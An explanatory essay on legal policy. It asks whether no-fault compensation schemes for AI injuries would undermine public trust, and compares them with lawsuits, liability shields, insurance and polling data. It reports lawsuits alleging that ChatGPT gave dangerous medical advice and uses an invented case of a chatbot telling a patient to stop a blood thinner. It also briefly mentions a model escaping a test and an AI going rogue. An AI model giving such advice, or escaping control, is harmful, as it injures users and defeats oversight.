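# Does Replacing AI Lawsuits with Compensation Schemes Undermine Public Trust in AI Accountability?

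## What is given up when a compensation scheme replaces a lawsuit?

When a product or service injures someone in the United States, the usual legal remedy is a tort lawsuit, a civil claim in which the injured person asks a court to make the responsible party pay. The main alternative is a compensation scheme, a body outside the ordinary courts that pays injured people under set rules. Many schemes are no-fault, meaning they pay without proof that anyone was careless or that a product was defective. Governments have set up schemes for workplace injuries and rare vaccine reactions, and Congress created one for victims of the September 11, 2001, attacks. None exists for AI, though some scholars and policymakers would like one. The worry is that the public would see such a scheme as a way for AI companies to stay out of court.

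On October 13 and 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed 13 new complaints against OpenAI, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Dangerous medical advice is among the harms the states allege, and two private suits make the same allegation. Scott Winters sued in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a clot in his lungs nearly killed him, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. OpenAI says its chatbot is not a replacement for medical professionals. In the other suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

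In an invented case, Ellen is 58 and takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat. She asks a chatbot whether to stop the drug before dental surgery. The chatbot advises her to stop for two weeks and does not suggest calling her doctor. On the ninth day she has a stroke and loses most of the use of her right hand. Her medical bills come to $90,000 and her lost wages to $150,000.

### Ellen sues

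Her lawyer begins by filing a complaint. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the complaint in a federal suit describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has the power to hear the case and asks for relief, usually money. It also needs a legal theory. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a commentary sceptical of relying on tort law to manage AI, explains the two obvious ones. Under negligence, Ellen must show that the company failed to take precautions a reasonably prudent developer would have taken, given how foreseeable and serious the harm was and how much a safeguard would have cost. Under strict liability, which courts apply to some products and some dangerous activities, the company can owe her money however careful it was.

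The company will probably reply with a motion to dismiss, arguing that even if everything in the complaint is true, the law gives Ellen no claim. If the judge agrees, the case is over and she gets nothing. If not, the judge usually holds a conference and sets a schedule for discovery, according to U.S. Courts.

Discovery is the stage in which each side can compel the other to produce documents and testimony. Ellen's lawyer can demand the company's test results on medical questions, complaints from earlier users and the messages in which engineers discussed adding a warning. The lawyer can also take depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath and their answers are transcribed word for word. A private citizen has almost no other way to get an AI company's internal records. These records go to Ellen's lawyer, though, and the public generally sees them only if someone files them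 in court or shows them at trial.

After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. The parties can also settle at any point, which ends the lawsuit without a judgment, and judges encourage this. If neither ends the case, it goes to trial, where Ellen has to persuade a jury, or a judge sitting alone, that the company is more likely than not responsible for her harm. If she succeeds, the jury or judge decides how much the company owes her. The award can exceed her $240,000 in bills and wages, because tort damages also cover pain and the loss of things she used to be able to do. The judgment is public, and the company can appeal.

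### Ellen files a claim instead

Suppose Congress had created an AI injury scheme funded by a levy on developers. This is a simple version, and real schemes differ considerably in their details.

Ellen fills in a form and attaches the chat log, her hospital records and her pay slips. She may not need a lawyer. A caseworker then checks whether the scheme covers that chatbot and that kind of injury, and whether the advice contributed to the stroke. Under no-fault rules, Ellen doesn't have to prove that the company was to blame, but cause can still be hard to prove because people with irregular heartbeats have strokes anyway. She could find herself arguing with the scheme's medical adviser over much the same point that the company's expert witness would have raised in court.

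If Ellen passes, the caseworker turns to a schedule of payments, a table that sets the amount for each kind of loss. Suppose this one covers all medical bills and two-thirds of lost wages, and adds $40,000 for permanently losing the use of a hand. Ellen receives $230,000. If she thinks the caseworker chose the wrong row or misjudged the cause, she can ask a second official to review the decision, and in many schemes she can then appeal to a tribunal.

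That could take a few months, while a contested lawsuit could take years, and Ellen never has to prove that the company did anything wrong. But nobody in the process asks why the model gave that advice, or who at the company knew that it might. The company has paid its levy and doesn't have to appear. Ellen has given up the chance of a larger sum and her lawyer's power to demand documents. The public has given up the complaint, the judge's rulings on it, and whatever a trial would have brought out.

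### Whether she can still sue

How much of this is lost depends on the scheme's legal form. The later evidence comes from schemes of three forms, and results from one form do not directly apply to another.

- Exclusive remedy. The scheme is the only way to get compensation, and the law bars lawsuits. Workers' compensation in the United States mostly takes this form. Ellen files a claim or gets nothing.
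- A voluntary fund with a waiver. Ellen may sue or take the money, but to take it she must sign a waiver, an agreement to give up the right to sue. The September 11 fund took this form.
- A fund that leaves lawsuits open. Ellen can take the payment and sue as well.

A legislature can make suing unattractive without abolishing the right to sue, so high take-up of a voluntary compensation scheme is weak evidence that people were content to give up a lawsuit. Heaton, Waggoner and Morikawa (2015), in *Victim Compensation Funds and Tort Litigation Following Incidents of Mass Violence*, point out that victims of September 11 who preferred to sue had to do so in a single federal court, and that Congress capped their damages at the airline's insurance coverage. Fewer than a hundred litigated, while the fund paid more than $7 billion to 5,562 people.

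Most of the funds that followed mass shootings and similar tragedies have left lawsuits open. The same researchers asked 1,558 American adults to imagine that a shooting at a concert had injured a friend or relative, and randomly varied whether a fund existed, how large the loss was and how much the fund paid. Respondents were less likely to say they would sue when a fund paid, even though accepting the money would not have limited their right to sue. A substantial fraction said they would still sue after full compensation for their economic loss, some because they worried about future costs and others because they wanted the responsible parties held to account. Respondents were imagining an event and faced no legal bills, but the result suggests that such a fund for AI harm would reduce the number of lawsuits without ending them. The remaining lawsuits could still bring documents and rulings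 into public view, but none would remain if the fund were the exclusive remedy.

A liability shield, by contrast, is a law that limits or removes a company's exposure to lawsuits, with or without a fund to replace them.

### Most lawsuits never reach a trial

Almost no one who sues gets a trial, so choosing a compensation scheme over a lawsuit rarely means giving up a day in court for a payment.

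Federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 30, 2025, and 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. In 1990 the share was 4.3%, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. Among personal injury suits between citizens of different states, excluding vehicle, maritime and health-care cases, 115 of 162,125, or 0.07%, reached trial. Mass litigation over a few products probably inflates the number of cases in that group, so the odds for a one-off case like Ellen's may be better, but not by much. Vehicle injury suits between citizens of different states reached trial 0.7% of the time.

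Ellen might well be in a state court, as Winters is, and the figures there are similar. In the states that reported figures for 2024, juries resolved between 0.0% and 2.3% of tort cases, according to *How Low Can They Go?* (2025). The report is by the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns to protect the civil courts, and uses data from the National Center for State Courts.

The other 98 or 99% do not all settle. Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, trace the popular claim that 95% of cases settle to studies that subtracted trials from filings and called the remainder settlement. They trained a language model to classify the docket sheets, or courts' running logs, of 346,916 federal civil cases from 2016 and 2017. The parties themselves resolved all or part of the dispute in about 57% of the cases. Counting only cases with some sign of mutual agreement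 on the docket lowers the figure to about 30%. Judges threw out many of the others. Injury cases probably settle more often than average, since an older study of Hawaii's courts, cited in the paper, found that 84% of tort cases did. But some plaintiffs in Ellen's position lose on a motion and receive nothing, and none of these figures include injured people who never find a lawyer.

So a scheme should usually be compared with a private settlement, sometimes with a dismissal, and only rarely with a trial. Settlements can be quite opaque. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a company that hosts chatbots based on real and fictional characters, agreed in principle to settle suits by families whose children had died by suicide or suffered psychological harm. The companies disclosed no details, and the court filings contain no admission of liability, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI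 agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). TikTok also settled a case over social media addiction on undisclosed terms, just before the trial began, according to the Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial Over Youth Addiction* (2026). Justia's *Settlement Versus Trial* notes that parties settle partly because they can agree to keep the terms confidential, and also to save legal costs and avoid an uncertain result.

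Compared with that baseline, a scheme gives up less than it first appears to. It is also more open about payments, because anyone can read a published schedule, while the sum in a confidential settlement is secret.

Still, a lawsuit can inform the public even if it settles. Before the Character.AI settlement, Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died, had made detailed accusations in a public complaint, and a federal judge had refused to dismiss it. Even a small number of trials can also affect many settlements, because a settlement offer is largely a guess at what a jury would do. Alexander and colleagues cite a related point that the legal scholar Richard Posner made in 1973, that without trials, later litigants lose the means to estimate their chances. A compensation scheme that replaced lawsuits entirely would end these verdicts. If it barred the suits that families have brought against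 OpenAI in San Francisco, it would also leave unresolved whether the law can hold the company responsible, which was still an open question as of KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (December 2026).

### Satisfied claimants, a trusting public and a company that answers

"Would people accept it?" runs together several questions that can have different answers.

Claimant satisfaction is what a claimant such as Ellen thinks of how the scheme treated her and what it paid. Public trust is the belief, among people who mostly have no claim themselves, that those who cause harm will have to answer for it. Legitimacy is the closely related belief that a court or scheme has the right to decide and deserves to be obeyed. Actual accountability is whether the company had to explain itself, pay because of what it did, or change the product, regardless of what anyone believes.

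Suppose Ellen gets her $230,000 within months and tells her friends how much the scheme helped her. Then a newspaper reports that 400 other people have filed claims over the same chatbot and that no one from the company has had to answer questions about it. Ellen is satisfied, but public trust drops. If the scheme also passes its claims data to a regulator, which makes the company fix how its model handles questions about medication, accountability improves. Trust stays low because nobody reported the fix.

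A trial can increase public trust even when the claimant loses. Ellen spends four years in litigation and loses because the jury thinks she would have had the stroke anyway. She is bitter and in debt, but viewers who watched the company's executives testify may come away thinking that the system works.

People other than the injured person can also hold a company accountable. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October acted on behalf of their states, and a scheme for private claims would not stop them unless the legislature wrote it to do so. Ordinary people may value trials less than lawyers expect. Robbennolt, Bregant and Winship, in a 2023 study that Alexander and colleagues cite, found that laypeople preferred settlement to trial because it is cheaper and quicker. But someone can prefer settlement for those reasons and still think that companies which settle get off lightly.

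### What would count as undermining trust

A compensation scheme undermines public trust in AI accountability only if it leaves that trust lower than it would otherwise have been. A poll showing that few people trust a scheme is not enough to establish this, because few people may trust the courts or the companies either. The evidence has to compare the scheme with what would really have happened without it, which for most injured people is a settlement or nothing.

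The clearest test would be an experiment on the general public. Researchers would describe the same AI injury and the same payment to everyone, randomly vary whether the money came from a scheme, a confidential settlement or a verdict, and then ask whether the company had been held accountable for the harm. Lower trust in the scheme group than in the settlement group would support the claim that schemes undermine trust. If trust were lower only than in the verdict group, the claim would be much weaker, because few cases end in a verdict. Researchers would also need to vary whether the scheme bars lawsuits or only adds another source of money, since a bar may well offend people more. The concert-shooting experiment is a good model for the method, but it measured willingness to sue, which is at best related to trust.

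Real schemes offer evidence with higher stakes but worse controls. Heaton and colleagues point out that nobody can observe how the same victims would have behaved without the fund, and that finding out would require several nearly identical tragedies with different funds. The best substitute is to measure public trust before and after one place replaces lawsuits with a scheme, and to compare the result with a similar place that kept its lawsuits. Even then, a change in trust would have to last beyond the first round of headlines to mean much.

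Surveys of claimants are much more common, but they are easy to misuse here. They measure satisfaction, and in a voluntary fund they cover only the people who chose the fund, who probably minded giving up a lawsuit less than those who refused. Claimants' satisfaction is some evidence of how the wider public would feel, but it doesn't settle what people without a claim believe. No opinion survey can show whether anyone is actually held to account, which takes records of what companies disclosed, paid and changed.

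## Who proposes compensation schemes or liability limits for AI, and on what terms?

No jurisdiction appears to have replaced AI lawsuits with a compensation fund. New Zealand comes closest, though it did not design its scheme for AI. Since 1974, a national no-fault scheme there has paid people for accidental injuries, and the law bars them from suing the person at fault for the same loss. Those rules would probably cover physical injuries caused by an AI system. Elsewhere, compensation funds for AI harm seem to exist only as proposals, mostly in articles by legal scholars.

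Several of the bills legislators have drafted are liability shields that create no compensation fund. They are easy to confuse with compensation schemes because supporters of both make the same complaints about the courts.

### The complaints about lawsuits

One complaint is that lawsuits are slow. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that a no-fault scheme only has to check that harm occurred and falls into a covered category. Victims can then predict when they will be paid, and companies can predict what they will owe. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, written with Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, adds that most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. Discovery can still reveal some of what went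 wrong before a settlement.

Lawsuits are also expensive. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that victims receive roughly 50% of the compensation awarded in tort litigation, while lawyers' fees and administration consume the rest. Ball puts the figure at 85% for the no-fault federal vaccine injury programme. At those rates, a scheme could give Ellen her $230,000 at a total cost of about $271,000, while a company would have to pay about $460,000 for her to receive the same sum through a lawsuit.

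This estimate is weaker than it looks. Ball's only source for it is a primer on tort liability that the Congressional Budget Office published in 2003, before there were any claims about chatbots. The vaccine programme also has an easier job than an AI fund would, because it covers a known set of products and has a list of recognised injuries. No such list exists for chatbots, and a fund that had to determine cause in every case would spend much more on experts and hearings. Even with low overhead, a scheme might not earn public trust, because it could pay out 85 cents of every dollar and still leave people thinking that the company had escaped responsibility.

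The complaint about proof is the best supported. In *Who Foots the Bill?*, a 2025 conference paper, Tran argues that negligence law expects a court to find a careless act and trace the harm to it, but developers often cannot explain why their own model produced a given output. The work may also be split among several companies, with one collecting the data, another training the model, and a third adapting it and selling it to the public. Even if each company met the standards of its industry, the combined product can still hurt someone.

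How much this matters depends on the case. Ellen has her chat log, so nobody can dispute what the chatbot told her. An applicant rejected by a lender's model may never learn why, or even that a model was involved.

Ellen has a different problem, which Haykel thinks people have neglected. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a plaintiff who is even 1% to blame for an injury recovers nothing for negligence. In another 33 states, the plaintiff recovers nothing once their share of the blame reaches 50% or 51%. The company's lawyers would certainly ask Ellen why she didn't phone her doctor. If she lived in Maryland and the jury thought she should have, her negligence claim would fail.

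Shifting the burden of proof could address this without a fund. Haykel suggests that the law could presume the developer responsible if its AI agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice, unless the developer proves that it had reasonable safeguards. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, in force since December 2024, goes some way toward this by covering software and letting courts presume a defect in some circumstances. A companion directive would have eased the burden of proof in other AI claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025.

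A no-fault scheme would still leave Ellen to prove cause, which is the weakest part of her case.

### Funds that pay without proof of fault

In *Who Foots the Bill?*, Tran proposes a publicly funded, no-fault compensation scheme. It is much narrower than a general AI fund because it covers only harm from regulatory sandboxes, in which a government lets companies test new products under supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed.

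Tran argues that taxpayers should pay for a company's mistake in a sandbox trial because the state helped create the risk. The state designed and supervised the trial, and it suspended some of the rules whose breach an injured person would otherwise cite in court. Existing sandboxes mostly make the companies pay. The EU's AI Act makes providers fully liable for any damage to third parties during a trial, and Utah's law expressly exempts the state from any claims.

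Tran also claims that the scheme would raise public trust, while critics of such schemes fear the opposite. Because no company can credibly promise that an experimental technology will never hurt anyone, Tran expects people to be more reassured by a system that admits this and promises to look after them. Tran describes this as a change from "trust me" to "we've got you covered". Companies might also report problems more openly if they didn't fear punitive lawsuits, and regulators could use the claims data to spot dangerous products.

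The argument is plausible, but Tran has no data to test it and calls the analysis primarily conceptual. The argument also depends on people mainly wanting to know that someone will pay. If they mainly want the company to answer for what it did, the same scheme could lower trust.

It is unsettled whether the scheme would replace lawsuits. In *Who Foots the Bill?*, it runs alongside strict liability, so an injured person could still sue the company. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025), a shorter paper for the same conference, leaves to future research whether the scheme should supplement litigation or replace it. This is probably the most important term in the proposal for public trust.

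In 2024, a legal scholar proposed a more detailed fund for the European Union. It would cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm from AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for listed sensitive uses. Claimants would not have to show a defect. Developers would finance the fund, but distributors would pay where the developer is outside the EU. One official would decide simple claims, and a panel of three would decide harder ones.

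Tort law would still govern property damage and financial loss under this design. The fund would apparently take over injury claims, although the proposal does not expressly bar injured people from suing. It does suggest that the fund could sue the company to recover what it had paid. The fund would have more money than an injured person like Ellen and could sustain a longer lawsuit.

Haykel treats no-fault payment as one option among several and is more specific about the risks. Car insurers set prices from long experience of accidents, but nobody has comparable data on AI, so a fund's administrators would be guessing at the levy. If joining were voluntary, the safest developers would have a reason to stay out because they would be subsidising the rest, and the fund could end up with only the riskiest. Developers who knew the fund would cover damage might also spend less on preventing it.

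Haykel proposes starting small, for example with payments that AI agents make without their users' authorisation, and keeping lawsuits as a fallback. In the twelve states with no-fault car insurance, people with severe enough injuries can still sue. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the responsible party can't or won't, and then seeks repayment from that party.

Harm that crosses borders is harder to deal with. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's freely available model. If the chatbot gives a patient false information, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but it is legally unsettled whether the American company owes anything.

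Treaties address a similar difficulty in the nuclear industry. Reactor operators are liable without proof of fault, and victims have a single place to claim. Under the Paris Convention, compensation comes in layers of at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from the member states together. But because the treaties place all liability on the operator, other negligent parties are not held liable. Tran notes that Germany and Austria objected to this when governments were drafting the convention.

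Tran proposes no equivalent institution for AI, partly because the United States and China would be unlikely to agree on one. The paper also reports that few scholars want governments to underwrite AI compensation in full, because taxpayers would bear the losses while companies kept the profits. I expect people who already distrust AI companies to make the same objection.

### Shields with no fund behind them

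Ball complains that little tort money reaches victims, but the proposed plan has no compensation fund. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit the developer every year. In return, the developer would be immune from tort suits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Someone who lost their savings to an AI-assisted fraud could still sue the fraudster, if he could be found, but would otherwise get nothing.

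Ball mainly argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. A victim of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because phones have so many uses that the company, if it were liable, would be paying for a large share of the world's crime. Ball adds that juries have no expertise in AI, that plaintiffs tend to sue whichever company has the most money, and that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

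The comparison with telephones has some force, but a phone line only carries what the fraudster says, while a model may write the fraudulent message itself. Tran, who also wants to relieve companies of some liability, concedes that existing rules have not yet demonstrably impeded innovation. Ball's shield has limits, since Ball thinks a developer should probably face a lawsuit if its own model escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

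Haykel describes two bills from 2025 that offer a similar bargain. California's SB 813 would also use private bodies, but it would give certified developers a defence against suits for personal injury and property damage, which is much broader than Ball's protection against misuse. The private bodies would have to publish annual reports on safety and remaining risks. Senator Cynthia Lummis's federal RISE Act would protect developers when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, relies on their system and it makes a mistake. The professional would be responsible for the harm, and the developer would have to publish detailed documentation, including known failures. A similar Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit developers' liability without creating a fund.

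With liability shields, companies would disclose more to the public before anything went wrong than tort law usually requires. But these disclosures would not concern a particular injury, and the injured person would have no part in them.

Critics also doubt that the oversight would be effective. Haykel points out that private bodies need developers as clients to stay solvent, so they may compete by being lenient, and a developer that dislikes scrutiny can decline to join. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* identifies the basic problem as overseers having no money at stake. Car insurers fund honest crash ratings because they pay for the crashes, and the commentary proposes creating the same incentive in AI by requiring developers to carry liability insurance.

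### Making developers liable without fault

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wants to make some lawsuits easier to win. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis) sets out a model bill that the institute released in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. The bill would class developing the most powerful models as an abnormally dangerous activity, make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and bar them from arguing in their defense that the model acted on its own.

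The bill counts harm as catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It adds up the deaths or injuries from a single developer's models over twelve months. Ellen could use the bill if chatbots from her company had seriously injured 500 people in a year, but if they had injured 400, she would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product law, which the bill leaves in place.

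Under the bill, victims could sue alone or as a class, even if the user agreement sent disputes to private arbitration. A state attorney general could also sue. Businesses that only use or resell someone else's model would be exempt from the bill, but not from other laws.

Neither strict liability nor a no-fault scheme requires anyone to work out who was careless, so a strict liability trial might reveal less about the company's conduct than a negligence trial would. But the company would still be the defendant in a public court, and a judgment against it would record that it was responsible for the harm, whereas a payment from a fund records only that the claimant was eligible.

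### Insurance and shared liability

Liability can compensate people only to the extent that the company can pay. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The company also disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are pulling back from AI and that government should help build a proper AI insurance market.

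Dattani, Trout and Kvist propose that the leading AI companies insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Since a disaster at one company would cost all of them money, the mutual would have a reason to enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, they cite the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so the argument is not disinterested.

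Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes, so a mutual would have nothing to insure without lawsuits or the threat of them. The mutual is also the only plan here that includes an expert review of what went wrong, but the reviewers would be other AI companies. Unless the mutual published their findings, the public would learn no more than it does from a confidential settlement.

Other writers would spread the cost differently. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading developers share any liability that one of them could not pay, which would increase the money available to victims and give each company a reason to watch its rivals. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring but non-catastrophic losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme ones.

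Ellen's position varies a good deal from one plan to the next:

| Plan | Who would pay her | Could she sue the developer? | Who would get an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran's sandbox scheme | The state, if the chatbot was in a supervised trial | Yes, unless the scheme replaced litigation | No one, though regulators would see claims data |
| EU injury fund (2024) | AI companies, if she lived in the EU and the chatbot counted as high-risk | Probably not for her injury | A court, if the fund sued |
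| Ball's shield | The developer, if she won | Probably, unless a court thought she had misused the chatbot | Private auditors, but not about her case |
| California's SB 813 | The developer, if its defence failed | Yes, but certification would give it a defence | Private auditors, who would report yearly |
| RISE Act | The developer, if she won | Yes, because no licensed professional was involved | The public, but only through general documentation |
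| Tsalidis's strict liability bill | The developer, if she won | Yes, and without proving fault if enough others were hurt | The court |
| Dattani's mutual insurer | The insurer, if she won | Yes | The court, and other AI companies |

### Where US policy stands

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation. It recommended barring states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, which is close to Ball's shield against misuse. By October the emphasis had changed. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and predicted conflict over who pays.

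A government can hold both positions, wanting developers to pay when their own models go wrong but protecting them when a criminal misuses one. In practice, though, accidents and misuse would be hard to tell apart, and developers would have a strong incentive to describe an accident as misuse.

The RISE Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers of Congress pass it first. Neither the Act nor the administration's approach includes a compensation fund. The lawsuits against OpenAI are going ahead under existing law. Anyone who now proposes an AI compensation scheme as the exclusive remedy will be asking the public to give up a kind of lawsuit it has been reading about for months.

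## What does the public expect when AI causes harm?

A compensation scheme can only damage trust that people already have, and Americans have little trust in the government or companies on AI. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from February 17 to 23. Only 5% had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, while 67% had "not too much" or "none". For confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the shares were 8% and 59%, according to the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026). Including those who answered "some", about a quarter of the public had at least some confidence in the government on AI, and a third had at least some in the companies.

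*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about using it. Asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, 5% said yes, 47% said no and 46% didn't know enough to say.

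The 74% is probably a little high because Quinnipiac asked only whether the government was doing enough or not. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens, conducted from February 17 to March 20, that also offered the answers "about the right amount" and "too much". Even so, 65% chose "too little", as did 53% of Republicans.

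Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has fallen most sharply among young adults. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which draws on research with Bentley University, reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to do so, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

None of these questions measures the kind of public trust at issue here, the belief that those who cause harm will have to answer for it. Someone can think OpenAI is irresponsible and regulators are useless, and still believe a court will make the company pay. That person may see lawsuits as the only part of AI governance that works, and a compensation scheme that barred lawsuits would remove that part.

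Low trust would also affect how people received a new scheme. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that, in a poll of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 43% thought the regulations AI companies have proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. If AI companies lobbied for a compensation scheme, many people would probably see it the same way, however well it paid. The same poll found 89% support for making companies publish the safety-test results of their most powerful systems. A no-fault fund would not produce that kind of information unless the legislature separately required it.

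### Most people want companies to be liable

In a 2025 poll by the online magazine The Argument, 79% of voters thought companies definitely or probably should be legally liable if following their chatbots' advice led to harm. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* also reports that 75% wanted to hold chatbots that give medical advice to the same legal standards as licensed professionals, and 73% wanted this for financial advice. Answers varied little by race, sex, income, education or 2024 vote. The article's text doesn't include the sample size or poll dates, so it is hard to say how precise the 79% is.

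Better-documented polls also find majorities, though not always as large. Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* reports an online poll of 1,700 registered voters that the advocacy group commissioned in September 2025. Of those voters, 62% thought that people harmed by false, misleading or illegal AI recommendations should be able to hold the companies liable for damages. Of these polls' questions, this one is closest to Ellen's situation.

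Support also depends on the harm. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws. About 80% of respondents nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. The survey also described five incidents and asked whether the company should face major fines or penalties:

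- An AI system persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide (70% in favour).
- It gives instructions to a terrorist (70%).
- It goes rogue and shuts down a power plant (69%).
- It causes a major error in a legal case (58%).
- It gives a student incorrect study help (43%).

People seem to judge how serious the harm is, and they don't want to punish companies for every wrong answer. But the question was about fines, which normally go to the government, so someone could support a large fine and have no view on how the injured person should be paid.

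In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), an advocacy group's online poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, only 8% preferred an approach in which AI producers faced no new regulation and users bore all responsibility for illegal activity, while 78% preferred mandatory safety measures. This counts against Ball's proposal to protect developers when criminals misuse their models, but not conclusively, because Ball would require safety audits in return and the poll's option did not include them.

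### Jurors can move the blame away from the company

Telling a pollster that companies should be liable is easier than deciding, as a juror, how much of the fault in a particular case belongs to the company. Some jurors blame the AI system itself, which the law does not allow.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 199 Americans recruited online. Each participant acted as a juror in two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

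Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. In one case, an author's manuscript leaked after an editor put it into an AI system. Three people who judged this case began by dividing the blame in the same way.

| | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
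| First juror's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror's revision | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror's revision | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave the company all of the AI's share of the blame. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third moved the blame to the author and the editor, leaving the company with a smaller share than it had at the start.

Participants blamed the AI in 97 verdicts, each one person's judgment of one case. In 71 of these (73%), some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. That figure includes people who, like the second juror, increased the other shares proportionally. This method is defensible, since American courts often use it to redistribute the share of a defendant who can't pay. Without these proportional increases, the figure falls to 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). Those 26 are about 7% of all the verdicts analysed,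 so the problem is real but uncommon.

It could still cost Ellen a lot, because she is both the user and the victim. Any blame taken off the chatbot goes to her unless it goes to the company. Suppose a jury thinks she is 30% at fault, the company 40% and the chatbot 30%. If the company takes the chatbot's share, she recovers 70% of her $240,000 in bills and wages, or $168,000. If the jury divides the chatbot's share between her and the company in proportion to their own shares, she is 43% at fault and recovers about $137,000. If it gives her enough of the chatbot's share to bring her to 51%, she gets nothing in the 33 states that bar recovery at 50% or 51%.

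Jurors probably wouldn't adjust their numbers to help the victim. In a third round, Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants a rule under which a small change in fault around a threshold could greatly change what the victim received, and a calculator showed them the effect as they typed. Only 10 of their 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned such a rule.

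The weight-loss case is the closest to Ellen's. A chatbot gave a user a diet plan and recommended seeing a doctor. The user passed the plan to a friend who had kidney problems, and the friend was harmed. On average, participants put 64% of the fault on the friend. In one group, 49 of 54 verdicts put no fault on the company. The researchers had written the facts to suggest that the company did not cause the harm, so this result doesn't predict how a typical chatbot case would go. But it suggests that many people who want companies to be liable for harmful advice would excuse a company whose chatbot had mentioned a doctor, which Ellen's chatbot did not do.

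This makes courts a less reliable source of accountability than one might expect from the polls on liability. Jurors can assign the company a smaller share of fault than they would have given the company and its chatbot together, and nobody would notice, because a real verdict form has no line for the AI system. But the experiment probably overstates the risk. Participants read a short description alone, while real jurors deliberate, and Ellen's lawyer would argue for much of the trial that the chatbot is the company's product. One participant made that argument unprompted, writing that if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

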